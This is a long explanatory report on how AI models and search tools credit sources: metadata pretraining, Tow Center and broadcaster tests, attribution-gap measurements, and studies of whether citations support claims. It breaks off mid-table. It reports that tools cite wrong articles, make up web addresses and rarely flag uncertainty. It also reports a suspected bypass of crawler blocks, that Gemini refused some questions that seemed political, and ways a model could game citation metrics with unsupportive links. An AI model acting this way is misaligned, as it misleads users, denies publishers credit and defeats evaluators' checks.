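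The junk was the same kind of biography as the useful text, and it wasn't false or badly written, but the people in it came up too rarely for the models to learn much about them. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm even without the symbol. The models had learned which text was worth memorising, which is different from learning which text was true.

### Grouping and reliability

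A model can't learn that a site is reliable unless it can tell which pages came from that site. But grouping pages by site can also help a model that learns nothing about reliability. Gao and colleagues suggest that MeCo may work because the model learns to prioritise useful sources, or simply because it organises its training text better. They haven't tested which explanation is right.

The results with scrambled addresses don't show whether grouping pages is enough to explain the benefit, because a model could learn that pages marked `7dsjuj3a-olp0` are accurate as easily as it could learn this about Wikipedia. The topic labels are better evidence that grouping alone is enough. They worked nearly as well as addresses, even though a page labeled "Technology leader biography" can come from a reliable or an unreliable site.

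Models trained with MeCo associate addresses with kinds of answers. On a common-sense test with no worked examples, putting the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before the question raised the score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while using the address of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%. But the model may only have been imitating a trivia site, so the result doesn't show that it gave trivia sites more weight in training, or that it would favor their content over 4chan's when the prompt mentions neither.

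Some more direct evidence comes from fine-tuning. According to Higuchi and colleagues, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that reliability tags helped models prioritise high-quality information.

Researchers could test this in pretraining by using sources that contradict each other. Suppose several usually accurate sites say that 14 taps failed in Millbrook, and a larger number of careless sites say 40. The researchers would train one model with addresses and one without, then ask both for the number without mentioning any source. If addresses help a model learn which sites are reliable, the model trained with them should answer 14 more often. None of the pretraining experiments above did this. MAPLE comes closest, but each of its competing answers is correct in its own country.

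### What a missing address costs

Losing source addresses removes the benefit of training with them only if the developer would have put them into the training text. Otherwise the loss makes filtering harder but, like a wrong licence label, leaves the text itself unchanged. For a developer who would have used the addresses, the best estimate of the loss is the one point MeCo gained, or the 50% more text needed to make up for it, measured on a model far smaller than today's leading ones.

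A model trained with addresses can come to depend on them and do worse when a user doesn't supply one. That is why the MeCo model without a cooldown scored only 50.3. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained with metadata had a perplexity of 10.45 on news articles without it, against 9.97 for a model trained without metadata, although the margins of error overlap. A developer can largely prevent this harm by including some text without addresses in training.

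A developer is more likely to lose some addresses than all of them. Gao and colleagues tested something similar by keeping only the most common 0.2% of domain names, which covered 42% of the text, and marking the rest "unknown". This kept most of the gain, scoring about 0.3 points below full MeCo, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The "unknown" sites were the smaller ones, which would probably include the *Courier*. A developer could replace missing addresses with AI-written topics, but for the 1.6-billion model, writing them took about as much computing as training the model.

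Copying causes a different problem, because the text gets a new address. When a blogger retypes the *Courier*'s claim, the new address groups it with the rest of the blog. Scrambling addresses doesn't imitate this, since pages from the same site still shared a code. A better test would give a known share of pages the address of another site that had copied them, then measure how much of the gain was left. Each 1.6-billion-parameter model takes roughly 1,500 GPU hours, so a university lab could run the test.

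## Asking AI search tools to name the source of a news excerpt

In February 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, even though such tools have the address of every page they fetch. The task was unusual and AI companies have since released newer models, so the figure is not an estimate of how often chatbots now get sources wrong. Later studies used more ordinary news questions and counted different things as errors.

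### The Tow Center's test

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. The researchers randomly picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They ran 1,600 queries in all.

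The researchers then checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right. An answer was "correct" if all three were right, "correct but incomplete" if something was missing, "partially incorrect" if some were right and others wrong, and "completely incorrect" if all three were wrong or missing. Two more labels covered tools that gave no information and publishers that had blocked the tool's crawler. The date didn't affect the label.

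Perplexity did best, with 37% of its answers wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Each tool got each excerpt only once, and a second try might have gone differently. The Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) describes an earlier test of ChatGPT alone, in which the researchers asked twice about the same *Washington Post* excerpt. ChatGPT first credited the *New York Times* and gave no link, then got everything right. But with 200 excerpts per tool, luck can't explain the 57-point gap between Perplexity and Grok 3.

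The tools rarely warned users that an answer might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but only 15 of its answers indicated any uncertainty, and it never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception, declining more often than it answered.

The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones, but also more wrong ones, because they declined to answer less often. In a hypothetical test of 100 excerpts, a free tool might get 35 right, get 40 wrong and decline 25, while a paid tool might get 40 right, get 55 wrong and decline 5. The paid tool identifies more sources, but a smaller share of its answers are right (42%, compared with 47% for the free tool).

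### Wrong articles and broken links

The most serious mistake was crediting the wrong article, which DeepSeek did for 115 of its 200 excerpts. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT credited an excerpt from a letter to the editor in the *Orlando Sentinel* to a *Time* article published ten days earlier. A reader who followed that credit would find a real article on a respectable site, but it would not contain the excerpt.

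Other answers had links that didn't lead to the article. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages, and it often made up an address even when it had identified the article correctly. Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's home page instead. Readers can recover from these mistakes more easily than from a wrong article, because an error page is an obvious warning and they can still search for the headline.

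### Publishers that had blocked the crawlers

The researchers expected the tools to identify articles from sites that allowed their crawlers and to decline when a site's robots.txt file blocked them. But Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, though the magazine had blocked Perplexity's crawlers and had no agreement with the company.

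Perplexity may have ignored *National Geographic*'s instructions, as *Wired* and a software developer had accused it of doing with other sites. The Tow Center acknowledges that a tool could also learn about a blocked article from other pages that mention it. That could easily explain one or two of the *National Geographic* answers, but it is a less likely explanation for all ten.

Access to a publisher's site didn't guarantee a right answer either. None of the 20 publishers had blocked Copilot, but it declined most of the queries. Ten had allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer, partly because it refused some questions that seemed to be about politics. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's crawler and its owner had a partnership with the company, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the paper and gave no web address for it.

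### Credit for republished copies

Some answers linked to a copy of the article on another site instead of the original. Even though Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, its paid version cited copies on other sites for three of the ten *Tribune* excerpts, and its free version cited an unofficial copy for one.

Blocking a crawler can lead an AI search tool to cite a copy instead of the original. *USA Today* had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, so ChatGPT cited the version on Yahoo News. The *New York Times* had also blocked it, and when given a passage from a *Times* feature about an endangered whale, ChatGPT cited DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarised the entire article. But *MIT Technology Review* allowed the crawler, and ChatGPT still cited a licensed copy on the site Government Technology. If a search finds several copies of the same text, the wording alone doesn't show which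 came first.

A licensed copy usually names the original publisher, so a careful reader can trace the article back. The DMS Retail copy didn't name it. Crediting either kind of copy sends readers to a site other than the publisher's. Mat Honan, editor in chief of *MIT Technology Review*, told the Tow Center that such a credit may be "technically correct" but doesn't point to the canonical source.

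The same problem can occur with ordinary questions. The technology site Futurism asked ChatGPT about carmakers that secretly sell data on people's driving to insurers, a practice the *New York Times* had investigated. ChatGPT based its answer on DNyuz, a site that had copied the *Times* story word for word, and didn't mention the *Times*.

Newer models may reach paywalled reporting in a similar way. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) turned on web search in low-cost models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI and asked them about 140 recent Canadian articles. The answers covered some of an article's distinctive reporting about as often when the article was paywalled (64%) as when it was free (70%). Bridgman and Owen think the models usually found the same story on a free site, though some cited paywalled addresses.

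The models linked to Canadian news outlets much more often than they named them. When asked a general question about the topic, they linked to a Canadian news site in 29% to 69% of answers, depending on the model, but named the outlet in only 1% to 16%. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, they named it in 74% to 97% of answers. Bridgman and Owen conclude that naming sources is a design choice. That is probably right, but the 97% overstates what a model can do unaided, because the model only had to repeat a name from the question.

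### A reader with an unsourced passage

The Tow Center's task resembles that of a reader who finds a paragraph from the *Courier* pasted into a Facebook post without credit and wants to know who wrote it. A tool that identified sources well could repair some of the damage from citation-stripping. In early 2025, most of these tools would have been more likely to give that reader a wrong answer than a right one.

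An ordinary search engine was better for finding an excerpt's source, but the test can't measure by how much, because the researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. Traditional search engines are good at matching exact strings of words. An AI tool may instead turn the excerpt into a shorter query about its subject, which would bring up other articles on it.

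The error rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions, because each excerpt had only one right article. Someone who asks how many taps failed in Millbrook can get a good answer from the *Courier*, the water company or another newspaper that checked the results. OpenAI called the 2024 version "an atypical test of our product", and the Tow Center accepts that its design may not reflect typical use. Making up a web address is still a fault, since a tool that can't find an article could say so.

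### The broadcasters' studies

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants with questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and whether they separated fact from opinion. The journalists looked for significant issues, which the companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines as anything that "could materially mislead the user".

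They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. The sourcing category was broader than the Tow Center's test. An answer could fail if it had no sources, if its source didn't support the claim (which a later section covers), or if it credited a broadcaster without linking to it.

Gemini accounted for most of the sourcing problems. The journalists found significant ones in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The four had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

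The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's result, because each one began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible." When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed its explanation to CBC, but none of its five links led to CBC. Over half of Gemini's answers credited a source this way but linked to a different site or had no link. Few people type such an instruction, so the problem may be rarer in everyday use. However, the other three assistants got the same instruction and made this mistake in at most 4% of answers.

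The tools made up some links. ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia article called "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor the policy exists. Norway's NRK worried that made-up links to its site might make readers think it had quietly removed stories.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved in the second round. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the number of answers with no direct link fell from 25 out of 362 to 1 out of 237. The improvement is more impressive because the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, although the methods also differed slightly.

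The EBU was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, the answers it was based on were over a year old, and the share of people who use chatbots for news had risen from 7% in 2025 to 10%.

The American network NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters, has since worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. This is the opposite of the Tow Center's result, but NPR's test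 measured whether a tool rejects a falsehood rather than whether it can name a source.

### Questions about the same day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on news that was often only hours old. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they used an AI model to write 150 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles in six languages, 2,100 in total. Each question had five options and asked about a specific detail, such as a figure or a place.

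| Chatbot | Questions answered correctly | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its tiny lead over Grok 4 may not mean anything. Chatbots that cited sources more often weren't reliably more accurate.

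The multiple-choice format made the scores higher than they would be in normal use. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70%. With web search turned off, the chatbots still got 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian questions right, far above the 20% they would get by guessing.

A chatbot could get a question right using any source with the same fact, without finding or citing the BBC article. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. Suzgun and colleagues note that the BBC restricts AI crawlers, so a low figure may mean that a company respects those restrictions. Claude still got nine out of ten questions right from other sites. Some of those sites may have done their own reporting and others may have repeated the BBC's, but the study can't show which did.

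Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. In one case, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that repeated the English figure got the question wrong. Of the six languages, Hindi had the lowest accuracy, at 79%.

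The chatbots did much worse when the researchers put a false detail in the question. One question asked for a figure "according to the Heritage Foundation", though the BBC article credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. Someone who had seen the figure without its source could easily make that mistake. On 100 questions with altered details, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%, barely better than guessing. NPR's propaganda questions may have been easier because fact-checkers often cover false stories, such as one about a bombed monastery, while no one had published corrections of the errors the researchers made up.

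### The same answer under three definitions of an error

The table shows how the three main studies would probably score four invented answers about Millbrook's taps if the researchers adapted their tests to the *Courier*'s article.

| Answer | Tow Center | EBU and BBC | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right number, with a link to an unauthorised copy | At least partly wrong | A sourcing problem, perhaps a significant one | Correct |
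| Right number, with an invented link to the *Courier*'s site | Partly wrong | A significant sourcing problem | Correct |
| Wrong number, with the right link to the *Courier* | Correct | A significant accuracy problem | Wrong |
| No answer | Counted separately | Left out of the percentages | Wrong |

The three headline error rates (over 60%, 45% and about 12%) are therefore not evidence of progress, even though the tests ran in that order. Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems in the broadcasters' study, and eight months later a newer Gemini model came first in a test on same-day news. The new model may well cite sources better, but its score in the later test did not depend on whether its links worked.

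## Web pages that AI search reads but does not credit

An AI search tool can read a page and use it in an answer without linking to it, so the publisher gets no credit even if the answer is right. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, call this the attribution gap. On a typical question in spring 2025, Google's and Perplexity's models left about three relevant pages uncredited. OpenAI's models appeared to leave almost none, but probably only because their logs omitted most of the uncredited pages. ChatGPT now finds far more pages per answer, and the size of its gap depends mainly on whether finding a page counts as reading it.

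### How the study counted pages

The data came from Search Arena, a public website where a user asks a question, two unnamed AI models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Strauss and colleagues analysed about 14,000 answers to 7,000 questions from March and April 2025. They covered eleven models that could search the web: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, five of Perplexity's Sonar and two of Google's Gemini. For each answer, they calculated:

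attribution gap = relevant pages read − pages credited

The researchers counted every page in a model's search log as both read and relevant because they assumed the company had already removed the irrelevant ones. They counted a page as credited only if the answer's text linked to it and the log listed it, which excluded links that led nowhere.

Suppose someone asks a tool about lead in Millbrook's schools, and it reads ten relevant pages and links to four. Its attribution gap is 10 − 4 = 6. The gap would be 0 if the tool linked to all ten pages, but also if it read none and linked to none. In the study, 39% of answers had no gap, but the logs for about two in five of those listed no pages.

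### Results for each company's models

The table combines the published results with counts and medians that Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave in a preprint with the same title.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no links | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages read | 2 | 4 | 10 |
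| Median pages credited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected gap on a standard question | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

The last row is an estimate for a question about current affairs, with five pages in the log and an answer of about 2,100 characters:

expected gap = P(any gap) × average gap when there is one

Sonar read pages without crediting them 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of about 3.1 pages. Gemini did so 70.3% of the time, with an average gap of about 4.3. But Sonar usually read ten pages, not five, and its median gap was 5, so the 3.1 estimate understates how many pages it normally left out.

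Overall, 30% of answers had no links. Just over half of these had no pages in the log, so by this measure there was nothing to credit. For the other 1,991, or 14% of all answers, the model had read pages but linked to none of them. Gemini wrote 1,381 of those.

Strauss and colleagues' finding that Gemini gave no links in 92% of its answers is hard to reconcile with another count from the same website. Arena, which runs the site, found that OpenAI's models gave the fewest links, at 2 to 2.5 per answer. For Gemini to average more than two links when 92% of its answers had none, the other 8% would need over 25 each. Strauss and colleagues rejected Arena's counts because those counts didn't adequately separate citations from search logs. But according to Google, Gemini's programming interface returns sources separately from the answer, and developers use them to build links into the text. The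 92% may therefore include answers that would show links in a finished product.

### Why a selective log makes the gap look small

If the log for the Millbrook question lists only six of the ten pages the tool read, the measured gap falls from 6 to 2, and if it lists only the four credited pages, the gap falls to 0.

Strauss and colleagues think GPT-4o's logs left out pages. About 7% of its links led to pages that weren't in the logs, and a limited test of OpenAI's ordinary search product showed far more page visits.

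The programming interface may explain a near-zero gap between the pages a model reads and the pages it cites. A developer who tested one of the GPT-4o search models for a project called Agent Ecosystem Testing found no way to get a list of all the pages it had consulted. OpenAI describes the interface's output as the answer plus a list of cited addresses, and a gap calculated from that list will be close to zero whatever the model read.

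This also casts doubt on the finding that GPT-4o answered 24% of questions without searching. OpenAI's *Web search* guide says that search models on this interface always search before they answer, so an empty log may only mean that the model cited nothing.

Logs can also make a gap look too large if they include pages that contributed little to the answer. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge both problems and can't tell which is bigger overall.

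### Links gained per extra page

Because two models answered each question, the researchers could also estimate what they call citation efficiency, the number of extra links a model gives for each extra page it reads. In simplified form:

difference in links = efficiency × difference in pages read + adjustments

The adjustments account for topic, answer length and the rival model. If a tool reads five more pages than its rival and gives two more links, its efficiency is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

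The eleven models' efficiency scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 and varied much more within companies than between them. Perplexity had both the lowest-scoring model, a version of Sonar Pro, and the highest-scoring one, a Sonar model with step-by-step reasoning. Telling GPT-4o the user's country raised its score from 0.39 to 0.43. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the differences come from design choices rather than technical limits.

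Better crediting is probably possible. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of open licences, published *Attribution in the Age of AI* in July 2026. *Attribution in the Age of AI* describes how Claude credits its sources. The software splits the retrieved text into chunks and gives each one an ID. Claude cites the IDs of the chunks that support its claims, and the user sees these citations as links.

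But the efficiency scores are weak evidence about any single model. One Gemini model scored about 0.43, although Gemini rarely linked to anything. This can happen because the formula compares differences, so the rival's habits affect the score. In an invented example, Gemini always reads five pages and gives no links, while its rival gives 0.4 links per page:

| Rival's pages and links | Gemini's difference in pages | Gemini's difference in links |
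|---|---|---|
| 10 pages, 4 links | −5 | −4 |
| 15 pages, 6 links | −10 | −6 |

Between the two rows, the difference in pages changes by five and the difference in links changes by two. Dividing two by five gives Gemini an efficiency of 0.4, even though it gives no links.

A model can score low and still give many links. In Arena's count, the Sonar Pro model that scored 0.19 gave two to three times as many links as Gemini.

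### Pages that a tool can rightly leave out

Some uncredited pages don't need a link. Suppose that of the six uncredited pages about Millbrook, two are about a different town with the same name and three only repeat the *Courier*'s report, which the tool did credit. The sixth has the water company's test results, where the tool got its number. Leaving out the sixth is the only clear failure, but the formula counts all six equally. Linking to the three copies would halve the gap without crediting any more reporting.

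*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the full dataset, found that reasoning models filtered out irrelevant pages and cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning. Users generally preferred the reasoning models.

Users seem to prefer answers with more links, even though more links don't make an answer more accurate. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with users' votes nearly as strongly as supporting ones were (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company could please users and shrink its measured gap between pages read and pages credited by adding links that don't support the answer.

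Some pages wrongly go uncredited because of their position in the list of sources rather than their content. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, gave models eight sources for each of 100 questions and rearranged them so that every source appeared in every position. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last. A small Gemini model showed no such effect.

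### What newer tools find, read and cite

OpenAI shut down the GPT-4o search models in July 2026. Its newer interface has an optional field that lists every web address a model consulted, and OpenAI says this list is often longer than the list of citations.

Chen and Koudas used these lists to study 651 questions about home internet service in the United States. GPT-5.4 nano consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3, leaving 23 uncited. All 22,315 of its citations were to pages on the lists. It cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th, so the uncited pages were largely low-ranked.

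The model may not have read all 26 in full. *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), by the search consultancy Resoneo, examined more than 1,200 answers captured from ChatGPT itself in July. For most pages, ChatGPT received only the title, the address and about 200 characters of text. It cited about 5,000 pages in total, and how many it read without citing depends on which pages count as read.

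| Pages counted as read | Total | Gap | Gap per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page the search returned | 58,000 | 53,000 | About 42 |
| Pages ChatGPT showed as sources | 7,600 | 2,600 | About 2 |
| Pages ChatGPT opened | 760 | −4,240 | About −3 |

The last gap is negative because ChatGPT cited thousands of pages that it never opened.

Marketing companies' estimates of how often ChatGPT cites the pages it retrieves differ for similar reasons. Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* found that ChatGPT cited about half the addresses it retrieved, while AirOps found that it cited 15%. Ahrefs warns that ChatGPT probably never opened some of the uncited pages. Peec AI reports that Perplexity did not cite 64% of the addresses it retrieved in February 2026.

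The share of answers without links has changed even more. The 2026 column below comes from answers that Chen and Koudas collected between June and September.

| Company | No links, spring 2025 | No links, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25% | 31% |
| Google | 92% | 16% |
| Perplexity | 11% | 96% |

Google and Perplexity almost swap places between the two studies. The studies used different models and questions, but such a large reversal probably reflects how each programming interface returned links, and how the researchers extracted them, more than how willing each company was to credit publishers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that only 8.8% of 2,848 answers about politics, health and the environment from four AI search engines had no citations. Results also depend on the month. ChatGPT's citations fell sharply from March 2026 and rebounded in May, according to seoClarity. The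 30% from spring 2025 is therefore not a good estimate for current tools.

### Opening the search logs

Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to disclose a standard record of each search. It would give each page a fixed ID, typically a hash of its address, and a relevance score assigned by the software. Anyone with the record could list the pages a model read, check which ones it credited and compare their scores. A high-scoring page with no link would be much better evidence of missing credit than a low-scoring one. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already has conventions for AI systems that could hold this information.

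OpenAI's new field provides part of this record, but it goes to the developer who sent the question, not to the publishers. A company could also leave pages out of the record. A hash can help a publisher find its own page there, but it can't show that the record is complete.

Publishers can't reliably tell from their server logs when ChatGPT uses their pages, because it stores copies and reuses them. In a test by Resoneo, one user asked ChatGPT for a page, and 22 minutes later a second user in another country received the same stored copy. The website's server recorded only the first visit.

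Strauss and colleagues doubt that every company will disclose its logs voluntarily. Google runs both a dominant search engine and a leading family of AI models, and full logs could help publishers demand higher fees, but a smaller company such as Perplexity might use openness to attract customers. The researchers therefore want business customers to require search records in their contracts, and regulators to make such records compulsory. They see shopping questions as a promising place to start sharing revenue with publishers, because the gap there was 76% larger than for other questions and a link can lead directly to a sale. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, founded and chairs a publishing company that such rules could affect, as the article discloses.

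In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to take steps to attribute search content clearly and accurately and to explain its methods to the public, according to Creative Commons.

### What Creative Commons thinks credit can achieve

Creative Commons argues that missing credit isn't an inevitable result of how AI works. It recommends giving a work's title, author, source and licence, which is more than most AI tools provide. But it opposes rules that would overburden open-source and non-commercial developers.

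Search tools can already link to a source that backs up a claim, but that source may not be the one that shaped the answer. Tracing an answer to training data is especially hard. Current methods quickly become unreliable as models grow, and even if they identified the right text, it probably wouldn't have its author's name attached.

Creative Commons calls proper attribution "necessary but insufficient". A writer can get credit and still lose the income from visits that funded the work, and Wikipedia can lose future contributors if people stop visiting it. If a chatbot credits the *Courier* and says that 14 taps failed, many readers will have little reason to open the newspaper's page.

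## Do cited pages support the answer, and did the model use them?

AI tools that search the web now mostly link to pages that exist and are on the right subject. But in a May 2026 comparison of the main commercial models, the cited pages supported the text only 39% to 77% of the time. Finding out whether a model relied on a page it cited is much harder. Experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite an unrelated page, although the best-known figure, 57%, does not measure how often this happens in everyday use.

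### Four questions about one citation

Suppose a chatbot writes that 14 of the 60 taps in Millbrook's schools had too much lead, and links to a page on the *Courier*'s website. The link could fail in four ways.

| Question | Example of a failure | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the address exist? | The model made it up | Request the page, then look for an archived copy |
| Is the page on the subject? | The page is about a school concert | Compare the subjects |
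| Does the page support the statement? | The page gives a different number | Compare the statement with the text |
| Did the model rely on the page? | The model remembered the number from training and added the link afterwards | Change the pages it receives and see what happens to the citation |

A citation has support if the cited page backs the statement, and it is faithful if the model used the page to produce the statement. If the model produced the number from its training and then found the *Courier*'s article, the citation has support but isn't faithful. If the model took the number from the article but miscopied 14 as 40, it used the page, but the page doesn't support the statement.

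### Addresses that never existed

Software can detect most invented web addresses by requesting the page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used this method to check the addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to 100 research questions. Two of the ten were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations.

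When a page didn't load, the researchers looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy showed that the page had once existed and the link had died. If there was no copy, they counted the address as invented. The table shows five of the ten systems, including the best and the worst.

| System | Addresses checked | Dead, with an archived copy | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
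| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Google's agent gave about 113 addresses per question, so by this count a typical report had 15 that never existed. For GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, none of the roughly 110 dead addresses had an archived copy. If these models had copied every address from search results, some of the dead ones would have been real pages that had since gone offline, so the models were probably making up some addresses themselves. Newer software can prevent this. In Chen and Koudas's test, GPT-5.4 nano cited only pages it had consulted.

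Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But the archive doesn't save every page, so some addresses counted as invented may have belonged to real pages. The paper also gives a total of 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but its counts for each system add up to 23,269.

The researchers gave three models a small program called urlhealth, which checks whether an address loads and whether the archive has a copy, so that they could replace bad links before finishing an answer. Over 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

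The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 such pages in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies to Claude's unclassified links, about 3% of its links were still dead, rather than 0.8%. The program also checks only that a page exists, so a model could improve its score by replacing an invented address with a working page that doesn't support the statement.

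### Working links to pages that don't support the statement

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Their software paired each sentence with its citation and downloaded the cited page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same subject as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

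| Model | Link works | Page on the subject | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

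Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5 on support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. All of these models now have successors, which may do better or worse.

The scoring rules may also make support look lower than it was. If a passage had one citation at the end, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant to cover only some of them. The software also checked each page separately. Suppose a sentence states that 14 taps failed and the council will replace them by June, citing the *Courier* for the first fact and the council's website for the second. Neither page alone supports the whole sentence, so both citations could fail.

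The sample may also be smaller than reported. Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but one model produced a usable report for 16.7% of questions and another for 83.3%, and neither percentage is possible with 130 questions. Those figures fit 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30.

In a second test, the researchers limited how many times a model could use its search tools. With a limit of two, cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's statements. This share fell to 46% with a limit of ten and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% at the lowest limit to 58% at the highest. The paper calls the average drop "approximately 42%", but it is 42 percentage points.

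Onweller and colleagues think the models suffered from information overload. That is plausible, but a model that reads more pages will probably also write more sentences that combine information from several of them, which the scoring penalises. Giving the judge all the pages cited for a sentence at once would help distinguish between the two explanations.

How much of each page the model sees also affects whether its citations are supported. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, used a small model on a laptop to write briefs from research papers. The papers supported 45% of the model's cited claims when it saw 400 characters of each paper it had retrieved, and 58% when it saw 1,500. ChatGPT received even less of most pages in Resoneo's test, so short extracts could be one cause of unsupported citations in ordinary chatbots, though a much larger model may cope with them better.

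### Where errors enter a research system

A deep research system often divides the work among several AI agents. A searcher finds pages and shortens them, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. An error at any stage can reach the reader.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems in August 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, and sorted the errors into four types. The examples here are invented.

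| Type of error | Example in a report about Millbrook |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The report says that three pupils fell ill, but the notes don't mention illness |
| Reliance on uncited input | The report gives the age of the pipes, which was in the notes without a source |
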